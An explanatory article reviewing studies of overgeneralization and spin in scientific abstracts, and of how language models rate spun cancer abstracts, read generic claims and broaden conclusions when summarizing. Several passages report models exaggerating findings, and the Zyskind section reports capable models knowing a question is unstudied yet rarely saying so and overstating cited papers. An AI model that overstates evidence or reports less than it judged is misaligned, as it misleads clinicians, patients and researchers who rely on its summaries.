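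Wording can imply causation even without an obvious causal verb such as "prevents" or "reduces". Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty Generalizations and Generics in Medical Research*, quote a paper that concluded that artificial sweeteners "might represent a modifiable risk factor" for cardiovascular disease prevention. A risk factor can be just a sign of higher risk. Calling it modifiable implies that people could lower their risk by changing it, which is a causal claim even though "might" makes it less certain.

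### How often scientists write this way

A team led by the psychologist Jasmine DeJesus examined 1,149 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 and found at least one generic sentence in the research summaries of 89% of them, UC Santa Cruz (2019) reported. According to *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020), about 16% of the sentences in abstracts that the team could classify were generic, compared with 40% in highlights, the very short summaries that many journals now ask for.

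DeJesus and her co-authors found no association between the number of participants in a study and its use of generics, though larger studies should contain more of them if authors fitted their wording to their evidence. They found fewer generics in articles that described the participants' racial background, perhaps because authors who think about who took part are also more careful about whom they make claims about.

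Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee found a similar pattern in 533 articles from four leading medical journals, all reporting prospective studies, which follow participants forward in time. In 52.5% of the articles, at least one claim or recommendation went beyond the countries studied, and 46% contained a generic about the results. Articles with broad claims didn't have significantly larger samples or cover more countries. Broad claims were nearly as common in articles that mentioned limits on how far their results applied (52%) as in the rest (56%).

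The broad claims in these articles could still be correct, because the coders considered only nationality and many treatments work much the same everywhere. Some don't, and the team cites evidence that clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, was less effective in Pacific Islanders. Only 10% of the articles with broad claims gave a reason to expect similar results in other nationalities. The 52.5% also includes recommendations and claims with words such as "may" or "can". Only 36% of articles contained the strongest type of claim, which had no such qualification.

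### Why scientists generalize

Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization Bias in Science*, argue that scientists often generalize automatically and unintentionally. They first point out that to work out exactly whom a finding covers, a researcher would have to consider every way of dividing a population into people it applies to and people it doesn't. For 100 people there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or more than 10³⁰. That is too many to consider, so anyone who thinks about people has to ignore most of the possible qualifications.

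People also drop qualifications they could easily have kept. In one experiment, participants tried to memorize statements about invented animals and misremembered 63.5% of the statements containing "many" as generics. Other experiments found that people who had to explain what they were learning looked for broad patterns and overlooked exceptions. Peters, Krauss and Braganza suspect that scientists may be especially prone to this because explaining is part of their job.

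The evidence about scientists themselves is less direct. In a 1971 survey, psychologists put about as much confidence in results from small samples as in results from large ones, despite their training in statistics. Psychologists have also known for years that Western participants are often unusual, yet they keep publishing claims about people in general, and peer reviewers keep accepting them. Peters, Krauss and Braganza think that most of these authors know about the problem but overgeneralize because of an unintentional bias. They note that DeJesus's team found unintended generics in its own papers.

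But people also follow conventions without thinking, so an unintended generic could just be a habit of scientific writing. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee found generics in 77% of articles in the *Lancet* and only 12% in *JAMA*. *JAMA* tells authors to avoid "speculation and overgeneralization", whereas the *Lancet* asks for "a general interpretation of the results". The journals also publish different studies, so their instructions may not explain the whole gap. Still, an automatic tendency shared by all scientists seems unlikely to produce such a large difference by itself, so if the tendency exists, authors and editors can apparently restrain it.

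Lack of space explains little of this overgeneralization, just as it explains little of spin. Highlights are shorter than abstracts and contain more generics, but "reduced" is no longer than "reduces", and "some" adds only one word.

Authors also have an incentive to write broadly, because they need to persuade editors and funders that their work matters. In three experiments with 1,578 participants, DeJesus and her colleagues found that readers judged findings more important when the summary was generic. The evidence that broad claims earn citations is weaker. In the medical sample, articles with broad claims had slightly more citations than others, but the difference was barely significant (P = 0.049), and articles with generics had no detectable advantage.

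These causes may reinforce one another, as Peters, Krauss and Braganza accept. A researcher who gets published by making bold claims may come to make them automatically. Separating the causes would require experiments with scientists as participants, and Peters, Krauss and Braganza also call for more of these. For example, scientists could be given the same results to write up under different journal instructions.

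### The case for broad claims

Science would be of little use if researchers never generalized. A doctor wants to know whether a drug will help the next patient, who wasn't in the trial. A claim limited to the 400 people studied at one clinic is unlikely to overgeneralize, but someone still has to work out what the result means for everyone else. The researchers who ran the study are often better placed to do that than their readers.

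Lemeire argues that generics can also express something percentages can't. In his theory, a scientific generic identifies one of the properties that make a category worth treating as a kind in that field. Some generics are about every member of the category. "Sound waves carry gravitational mass" reports a prediction from theoretical physics about all sound waves, so it doesn't need a sample size.

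Another defence is that scientists read generics with an unstated "other things being equal". Peters, Krauss and Braganza reply that researchers could use this excuse for any claim that fails to hold up elsewhere. The unstated condition also doesn't help readers who don't know which other things matter. A psychologist may realize that "people" means mostly Western students, but a newspaper reader probably won't.

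A generic claim with stated limits is often the best solution. One article in the medical sample concluded that a vaccine is "highly effective" in preventing diseases associated with the virus EV71 "in children aged 2–71 months". The present tense implies that doctors can expect the vaccine to work in future patients, and the age range keeps them from assuming that it works in adults. The sentence leaves out the country, which may or may not matter for this vaccine.

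Broader wording is appropriate for well-established findings. Many trials support the claim that statins reduce cardiovascular events, and a sentence limited to what happened to one trial's participants would poorly serve someone deciding whether to take a statin.

### How people and models interpret the same sentence

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, compared how laypeople, experts and language models interpret research conclusions. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals and wrote each in three versions, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Each of 432 people read all 18 conclusions, six in each wording, and rated on five-point scales how widely the finding applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to do something with it, such as share it or read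 more. The 192 laypeople had at most a bachelor's degree, and the 240 experts had a higher degree. The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Generics sounded broadest. Across all groups, including the models, the past tense lowered breadth ratings by 0.36 points and hedging lowered them by 0.30. The past tense raised credibility by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and hedging lowered it by 0.14.

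The table shows how each group's ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople.

| Group | Number | Breadth | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 136 | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | 65 | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Other scientists | 20 | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Other experts | 19 | +0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | 50 responses | +0.25 | +1.05 |
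| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50 responses | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted generics more narrowly than laypeople did, and both models interpreted them more broadly. Switching from generics to the past tense also made a bigger difference to both groups of experts than to laypeople. This counts against the explanation that experts read generics narrowly because they assume colleagues will supply the missing qualifications, since explicit qualifications should then have mattered less to them. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues conclude that experts notice how broad a generic claim is and are sceptical of it.

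They also argue that this scepticism comes from knowing the field rather than from advanced education in general, because the other scientists and experts didn't differ significantly from laypeople. That evidence is weak because there were only 20 other scientists, and their average rating of breadth was closer to the psychologists' than to the laypeople's.

The past tense may do little to stop lay readers from overgeneralizing. The published estimates imply that it lowered psychologists' ratings of breadth by roughly 0.7 points, laypeople's by about 0.25 and the models' hardly at all. Clelland and Haigh detected no difference when they showed 101 adults health headlines in the present or past tense, such as "helps teens" and "helped teens". Participants did find headlines with "some", such as "helps some teens", slightly less general and less important.

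Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the 345 people who chose a wording, 64% picked "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% picked the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". Another 87 people had no idea. ChatGPT-5 gave the generic in 52% of its responses and "suggests" in the other 48%. DeepSeek's answers were more like people's, with 56% for "suggests", 40% for the past tense and 4% for the generic.

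Hedging lowered credibility even though people preferred "suggests", perhaps because some of the hedged sentences in the survey used "might", which few people liked. One respondent objected that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that". Many thought "suggests" balanced confidence and caution well. Some favored the past tense, but critics said it made a finding seem to apply only to the participants, or made a treatment sound as if it had stopped working. ChatGPT-5 often justified the generic as clear and easy for non-experts to use.

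Fifty responses from a model all come from the same system with the same instructions, so they can't be treated like answers from fifty people. They differ mainly because the model chooses its words partly at random. With 5,000 responses, the researchers would know very precisely how ChatGPT-5 answers this questionnaire, but they would still have tested only two models. The margins of error therefore don't cover other models, later versions or differently worded questions. The researchers also used the models' public websites, where the companies control undisclosed settings.

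A high rating doesn't show that a model is wrong, either. The researchers didn't test which of the 18 findings apply to most people, so we can't assume the experts' lower ratings are correct. The rating scale also didn't separate how broad a sentence sounds from how widely the person or model expects the finding to hold. DeepSeek often cited related research to justify its ratings, and a high rating may be reasonable for a claim as well supported as the one about statins.

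Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues suggest that models may overrate the credibility of generics, and that this could explain why generics so often replace qualified claims in the model summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied. ChatGPT-5 fits this explanation, since it gave generics the highest credibility ratings and chose them most often. DeepSeek fits it less well, because it rated generics as much more credible than laypeople did but picked one as the best wording in only 2 of 50 responses.

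## Are language models misled by spun abstracts?

Spin in an abstract raises clinicians' opinion of a treatment slightly and language models' ratings much more. Both results come from Boutron's set of 30 spun cancer abstracts and their neutral versions. Her team tested them on clinicians in the SPIIN trial (2014), and Yun and colleagues later gave them to 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

### What spin does to people

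Boutron's team randomly assigned 150 clinicians to read a spun abstract and 150 to read a neutral one. The abstracts reported 30 trials, all with a nonsignificant primary outcome. The clinicians knew trials well, because the team recruited trial investigators, trial report authors and reviewers of French research grants. They rated how likely "treatment A" was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

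The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports an average of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 points (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

The clinicians also rated the spun trials as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1). Some of them may have noticed the poor reporting and still thought better of the treatment. But some of the spun abstracts didn't identify the primary outcome in their methods, so the neutral versions may have made the trials look better run. Spin also made clinicians more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3), which would have given them a chance to find the missing results.

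Patients may be easier to sway than SPIIN's readers. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested patients and caregivers with news stories about drug studies. Spin raised the perceived benefit by 1.7 points for studies done before human testing, 1.8 for early non-randomized trials and 2.3 for later randomized trials. SPIIN used different texts as well as different readers, so the larger effect may not be due to the readers alone.

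### The same abstracts, rated by 22 models

Yun and colleagues asked each model to rate both versions of all 30 abstracts on the same scale. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, nearly five times the clinicians' difference of 0.71. The gap ranged from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B, both small medical models. For every model except BioMedGPT, the gap was above the top of the clinicians' confidence interval.

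Extra training on medical text made no visible difference. The seven models that had it showed an average gap of 3.4 points, the same as the other fifteen. Size didn't reliably help either. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) had a gap of 4.40 points, twice that of the version with 8 billion. But the larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did slightly better than smaller ones from the same company.

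A model can have a small gap without reading carefully. For example, a model that gave every abstract a 7 would have no gap, but its ratings would be useless to a doctor.

### Recognizing spin without resisting it

Yun and colleagues also gave the models a short definition of spin and asked whether each abstract contained any. Half of the abstracts did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models averaged 67%. A few scored exactly 50% because they gave the same answer for every abstract.

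Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected spin with 97% accuracy, but it still rated treatments 2.50 points higher when the abstract contained spin. This difference was more than three times as large as the difference in clinicians' ratings. Six models detected spin with more than 80% accuracy, and they too were generally more affected by it than the clinicians were.

This may be partly because recognizing spin and rating a treatment were separate tasks. The rating instructions didn't mention spin and told the model to output only a number. Even a model that could recognize spin wasn't prompted to look for it, and couldn't write down what it noticed before giving a score.

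The high detection scores may also overstate how well models would do on ordinary abstracts. The spun texts in this set are published abstracts, and the neutral ones are versions edited by a single team. The edited versions often state outright that the treatment was not more effective, so a model could score well by looking for that statement.

### How spin gets into summaries

The models also rewrote each abstract for a fifth grader. Three of them then rated the treatments described in these summaries, and gave higher ratings when the summary came from a spun abstract.

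One pair of abstracts concerned a treatment for children with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote in its summary of the spun version that the treatment hardly changed how long the children lived, but also that "using Treatment A itself was a good thing for survival". It ended its summary of the neutral version by stating that the treatment was no better than the regular medicine. Other summaries kept the main result clear. For example, OpenBioLLM 70B wrote in its summary of a spun abstract about brain tumours that the treatment made no difference to overall survival or to how long patients stayed independent.

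This result shows only that the models' summaries kept the spin, as faithful summaries would. Yun and colleagues say it remains unclear whether models amplify spin. To find out, researchers would have to compare how much spin changes a grader's ratings of the abstracts with how much it changes the same grader's ratings of the summaries.

The size of the effect also depends on the grader. In a second experiment, with abstracts from other fields, the gap between summaries of spun and neutral abstracts was 0.80 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded them and about 1.7 with either of the other two graders. No human readers rated the summaries, so it is unknown which grader's scores came closest to a patient's reaction.

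### Can a warning fix it?

Yun and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, they told the model correctly whether the abstract contained spin. In the second, they gave the model its own earlier answer to that question, right or wrong. In the third, they asked the model to decide whether there was spin and then rate the treatment in the same reply. All three prompts included an explanation of spin and an instruction to be more sceptical of abstracts that contain it.

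The table shows how much higher the models rated the spun versions under each condition.

| Model | No warning | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 models | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
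| BioMedGPT 7B | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |

Detecting spin first brought the models' average gap close to the clinicians' 0.71, and five models had gaps smaller than that. But the gap may have shrunk either because the models assessed the evidence better or because they discounted the claims in every abstract, spun or not.

One example suggests that having a model detect spin first improves its judgement. Without a warning, GPT-4o Mini gave the spun colposcopy abstract a 7 and the neutral version a 3. When it had to detect spin first, it gave them a 4 and a 2. The spun version's score fell more, as it should, though the neutral version also lost a point.

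Other results suggest that the models became more suspicious in general. Asking them to detect spin first narrowed the gap between their ratings of spun and neutral abstracts, even for models that were bad at detecting it. Those models couldn't have been marking down only the spun abstracts, because they couldn't tell which ones were spun. The prompt may have made them read the numbers more carefully, or it may just have lowered all their scores. AlpaCare overcorrected and rated the spun versions below the neutral ones.

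Models may also rely on a label without checking it. Claude's 97% accuracy implies that it mislabelled two of the 60 texts. Yet its gap was 1.63 points with its own labels and 1.27 with the correct ones, which adds up to a difference of 11 points over the 30 pairs. If its other scores stayed the same, each wrong label shifted a score by five or six points, more than twice the effect of the spin.

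The experiment can't settle the question because every trial in it had a nonsignificant primary outcome, so a prompt that made models distrust all treatments would count as a success. A better test would include trials in which the treatment clearly worked, some of them with enthusiastic abstracts. A useful warning would lower the ratings of the spun abstracts but not those of the effective treatments. Researchers could also falsely label sound abstracts as spun to see whether the label alone lowers a model's ratings.

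The remedies did less well in the second experiment. Yun and colleagues collected 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research that human coders had identified as spun, and had GPT-4o write the neutral versions. The average gap without a warning was 1.99 points. A correct label cut it to 1.05, but the models' own labels didn't help (2.00), probably because the models detected spin only 60% of the time. Having the models detect spin first helped somewhat, though less than with the cancer abstracts. In practice nobody supplies a correct label, so users would have to rely on the remedies that did worse here.

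### Is the comparison with clinicians fair?

The second experiment makes it less likely that the models' reaction was specific to cancer trials, since all but one model still had a larger gap than the clinicians in SPIIN, though no clinicians rated the new abstracts. The smaller gap also shows how much the result depends on who writes the neutral versions. GPT-4o may have left some spin in, or Boutron's team may have made their versions unusually discouraging.

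The neutral versions often overstate the result in the other direction, as the one for fulvestrant did. A model that takes conclusions at face value will score the spun version too high and the neutral version too low, so the gap between the scores combines two errors. A third version, concluding that the trial did not show which treatment works better, would let researchers measure each error separately.

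The two versions also differ in which results they report, so even a careful reader might rate the spun one slightly higher. The ideal gap between their ratings therefore isn't necessarily zero.

Clinicians and models also worked under different conditions. Each clinician read one abstract and could think before answering, whereas the models had to reply with only a number. Each version averaged only about five human readers, which is partly why the clinicians' confidence interval is so wide. Since SPIIN's readers were mostly people who run or write up trials, they may have been harder to mislead than an ordinary doctor. Three of the 22 models had gaps no larger than the 2.3 points that spin added among patients, though those patients read news stories about late-stage trials rather than abstracts.

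Masking the drug names made the test better controlled but less realistic. With the real name, a model could draw on what it had learned about other trials, which might correct or reinforce the spin.

These caveats don't easily explain a fivefold difference, but they do make "language models are five times as easily misled as doctors" a poor summary of the result.

### Using models to find spin

Software for checking trial reports is older than chatbots. RobotReviewer (2015) assesses a trial's risk of bias, and DeSpin (2020) looks for several types of spin. Both use models trained for these tasks on labelled examples. A general language model needs only a prompt, so one researcher can now screen hundreds of abstracts.

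*Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo in June 2024 to detect spin in abstracts. Perlis first tested the model on the 60 SPIIN texts, four times each. It identified every spun abstract and correctly classified 91% of the neutral ones. This is far better than the average in Yun's study, perhaps because Perlis's prompt listed categories of spin as well as defining it. The model then flagged 296 of 663 abstracts (44.6%) from three leading psychiatry journals as possibly or probably spun.

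That figure is probably too high. The model flagged 43.5% of the randomized trials, whereas human coders who sampled trials regardless of outcome found spin in about 10% to 35%. If the model wrongly flags 9% of clean abstracts, as it did in the test, the true share of trials with spin would be about 38%. The false alarm rate could be higher in psychiatry, because the journals publish many successful trials and the SPIIN texts include none. A model might easily mistake justified enthusiasm about a successful trial for spin.

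Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, looked for spin without asking language models about it. They reasoned that a model should be able to tell from a clear abstract's conclusion alone whether the trial met its primary outcome. They asked three OpenAI models to judge this for 250 cancer trials, 104 of which had missed their primary outcome, first from the conclusion and later from the title and whole abstract. A trial was a candidate for spin if it looked successful from the conclusion but not from the whole abstract.

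The best model, o1, was right 92% of the time when given only the conclusions and 97% when given whole abstracts. Ten trials fitted the suspicious pattern. In six of them the conclusion didn't mention the primary outcome, in one it reported a benefit only in a subgroup, and in one it mixed the primary result with better secondary ones. The other two conclusions accurately reported which treatment was better, but o1 mistook the standard treatment for the new one.

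The method therefore found at most eight spun conclusions among 104 unsuccessful trials, far fewer than human coders usually find. It detects only spin strong enough to make a failed trial look like a success. It would probably miss cases where an author admits that the primary result was nonsignificant and then dwells on something more favourable. Editors may still find a short list of the most misleading conclusions more useful than a long list of debatable ones.

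The 97% also suggests that it matters which question a model is asked. An abstract usually answers the factual question of whether a trial met its primary outcome, but the authors' tone can influence the answer when the question is whether a treatment "would be beneficial". Koechli's trials weren't selected for spin, so the two studies can't be compared directly, but a user would probably be safer asking about the primary outcome first.

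Some spin is invisible in the abstract because the authors have replaced the planned primary outcome with another without saying so. To catch this, software has to judge whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested small open models on that step. "Glycaemic control", for example, counts as a match for a blood sugar measure called log HbA1c, but "pain" doesn't match "pain severity and knee range of motion". Three models voting together were right on 90% of 2,496 pairs, but answering "different" every time would have scored 79%. Older models that other researchers had trained specifically for this task did better. About a tenth of the language models' explanations for their answers contained invented material.

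### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the SPIIN comparison on models released in 2026. Today's models are far more capable than the ones Yun and colleagues tested, and many reason at length before answering, which might have a similar effect to the instruction to detect spin first. Several recent studies test related weaknesses.

The closest study, *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, Koechli and colleagues, 2026), reuses Koechli's 250 trials. The researchers gave the titles and abstracts to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models correctly identified whether the trial had met its primary outcome in 96% to 97% of cases. The researchers then reversed the primary result in every abstract, changing as little else as possible, and the models' answers matched the altered text 96%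 to 99% of the time. These models therefore read an explicit result accurately and rarely override it with something they remember. That is reassuring when the abstract is sound, but it also means their answers depend on what the trial's investigators chose to write. The altered abstracts stated the false result plainly, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would handle a true result described in flattering language.

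The wording of a user's question also has some influence. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) showed trial abstracts to eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked questions such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Two answers to the same positive question agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to a positive and a negative question. Wording had an effect, but it was small compared with the inconsistency between answers to the same question.

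Research assessment provides more direct evidence that an author's wording still sways models. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, found that ChatGPT gave slightly higher quality scores to abstracts with phrases such as "the first attempt". The difference was about 0.1 points on a four-point scale, and some of those papers may really have been more original. Experiments that they review avoid this problem by changing only the wording. In one, researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 machine-learning papers to make their claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. Five AI reviewers generally gave the bolder versions higher scores and the cautious ones lower scores, although the size of the effect varied by model. The models were judging a paper's merit rather than a treatment's benefit, but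 the results suggest that confident language still influences them.

More capable models may still fail to act on problems they recognize. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a direct judgement, GPT-6-Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The models also overstated what related papers had established, and recognized most of these overstatements when they separately checked the papers' full texts. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between what they judged and what they reported.

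To fix this, Zyskind had the model judge the question and check each cited paper in separate steps, then build the answer from the results in a fixed format. This raised GPT-6-Astra's clear reporting from 8% to 95%. The method resembles the instruction to detect spin before rating a treatment, except that the answer has to reflect the model's earlier judgement.

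## Do AI summaries claim more than the texts they summarize?

They usually do, at least when the source is a medical abstract. Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models and reported that summaries from six of them were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to state a broad conclusion. But most of the changes they counted seem to be shifts from past to present tense, which may matter little to many readers. Models from 2026 also tend to make findings sound more certain.

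### How the study worked

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 AI summaries, of which 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts and 600 summarized full medical articles. Half of the abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. They chose four models when they began in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025.

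Two coders looked for generics, present-tense claims and recommendations in statements about a study's results. They called a text's conclusion "generalized" if it contained at least one of these and "restricted" otherwise. A third coder, who didn't know where the summaries came from, checked 100 texts. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, so different people can apply the categories consistently.

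Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the abstracts' summaries had one under three prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a summary. The step-by-step prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the task in steps, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Added to the study | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
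|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 2024 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 2025 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 2024 | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2025 | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 2025 | 89 | 76 | 93 |

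A summary can also be narrower than its source, so these totals don't show every change. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed 3, which raised the total from 20 to 65. Only 80 abstracts had a restricted conclusion, so the 48 are 60% of those it could have broadened. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 (89%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 (18%).

Summaries had far fewer chances to broaden the conclusions of general-science abstracts, because most were already generalized. Generalized conclusions appeared in 108 of the 200 abstracts, including 88 of the 100 from general-science journals. Published totals for both sets exist only for the four older models. With the plain prompt, between 83 and 91 of their general-science summaries had a generalized conclusion, about the same as the originals. Across all 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries had 33 more generalized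 conclusions than the originals, and 30 of those came from medicine. The study is therefore mainly evidence about abstracts from four medical journals, where authors usually report results in the past tense.

The Claude models had the lowest rates, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them for summarizing science. None of the three differed significantly from the original abstracts in the published analysis, but the newer ones may still have tended to broaden claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 medical abstracts and narrowed 2. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 28,000 tries. The published P value of 0.064 comes from a regression that estimates the effects of all the models, prompts and settings together, which seems to have obscured a fairly clear pattern. Claude 2 broadened 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed 13, so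 it showed no overall tendency to broaden claims.

Peters and Chin-Yee count ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models that broadened claims significantly, but its P value in the same regression, 0.047, is above the stricter threshold of 0.025 they had set to allow for running several analyses. Its raw counts, 26 abstracts broadened and 5 narrowed, are still hard to attribute to chance. A count of "six of ten" therefore depends on the method of analysis, and the rates in the table are more informative.

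### Why "39 times more likely" is wrong

Peters and Chin-Yee report most of their comparisons as odds ratios and use them to say how many times "more likely" a generalized conclusion was. The figure for LLaMA 3.3 is 39. That can't be a ratio of probabilities, because 20% of the medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion and 39 times 20% is 780%.

Generalized conclusions appeared in 20% of the medical abstracts and 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries, so the summaries were 4.45 times as likely to have one. The odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25, for the abstracts and 89 to 11, or about 8.1, for the summaries, which gives an odds ratio of about 32. The regression gives 39 instead because it adjusts for other settings and for differences between abstracts, which tends to move an odds ratio further from 1.

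The study's best-known number is also an odds ratio that has been reported as a ratio of probabilities. For 100 medical articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarize new research for other doctors. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports this as chatbots being "nearly five times as likely" to produce broad generalizations, and the paper's abstract has almost the same phrase. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* says "five times more likely to oversimplify". If 30% of the expert summaries had a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice the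 rate.

The comparison's average is also a poor guide to chatbots in general, because it covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and their results differed widely. Compared with the experts, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers used it through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, and none came from Claude.

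Utrecht University also says that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure is the net increase for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt, from 20 generalized conclusions to 93, and the researchers did not check whether any of those conclusions were inaccurate.

### The accuracy prompt that backfired

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The probability rose less than the odds did. Across the six models tested with and without this instruction, the average share of medical summaries with a generalized conclusion was 64.3% with it and 52.5% without it.

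DeepSeek accounts for more than half of that increase. Its total rose by 41, from 46 to 87, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose by 6 and LLaMA 3.3's by 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 7. Asking for accuracy therefore didn't raise the total for every model, and much of the increase could have come from one model's unusual response to the sentence asking for accuracy.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and think of little else, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this idea. The prompt also didn't mention tense or scope, so a model could follow it by getting every fact right and still write "reduces" where the abstract has "reduced". That would explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why it made DeepSeek so much worse.

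In a more recent experiment, a similar instruction did not backfire. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings and measured whether the paraphrases sounded more or less certain than the originals. With a basic prompt, 26.7% sounded more certain. This fell to 25.8% after adding an instruction to preserve the meaning, 24.6% after adding one not to hallucinate, and 19.4% after adding one to preserve the original certainty. With all three instructions, about as many paraphrases sounded less certain as more certain, so roughly 40% still changed the certainty. The researchers added each instruction to the previous ones, so the experiment doesn't show what "do not hallucinate" would do by itself.

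Another way to keep a model close to its source is to repeat part of the source in the prompt. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tried this with six models and eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology. When the prompt ended with one or two sentences copied from the abstract, the summaries shared more words with the abstract, even when the researchers had picked the sentences at random. Shared wording is a poor measure of a claim's scope, however, because changing one verb ending can turn a result into a generic claim.

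### Does a lower temperature help?

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0, the model nearly always picks the word it rates most probable. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a summary having a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, the usual setting in their tests. If half the summaries had a generalized conclusion at 0.7, about 19% would at 0. They advise people who can change the setting to use 0 for important work.

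Belem and colleagues found the opposite. The models they tested distorted certainty 9% to 20% more at temperature 0 than at 1, and most of the additional changes made findings sound more certain. The two experiments used different models and measured different things, so both results could be right. Lowering the temperature might produce narrower claims stated with more confidence, but more probably the effect depends on the model. The evidence is too inconsistent to recommend one setting for every model, and people who use a chatbot's website usually can't change the temperature.

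### Is a broader summary a worse summary?

In the published breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that became broader equals the number that moved from past to present tense in every condition. With the plain prompt, both numbers were 41 of 200 for GPT-4 Turbo and 10 of 200 for Claude 2. The number that became narrower also equals the number that moved from present to past. The definitions make this match likely, since generics are in the present tense and so are most recommendations ("doctors should offer the drug"). In practice, a conclusion seems to have counted as generalized if it was in the present tense.

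The older models rarely added or removed recommendations. In 800 summaries written with the plain prompt, they added one 19 times and removed one 30 times. New generics were more common than changes of tense, with 51 in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, but some appeared in summaries of abstracts that already had a present-tense claim, so they didn't change the overall classification.

A change of tense can be trivial or serious. Peters and Chin-Yee print several examples, four of which are shown here.

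| Abstract | Model's summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
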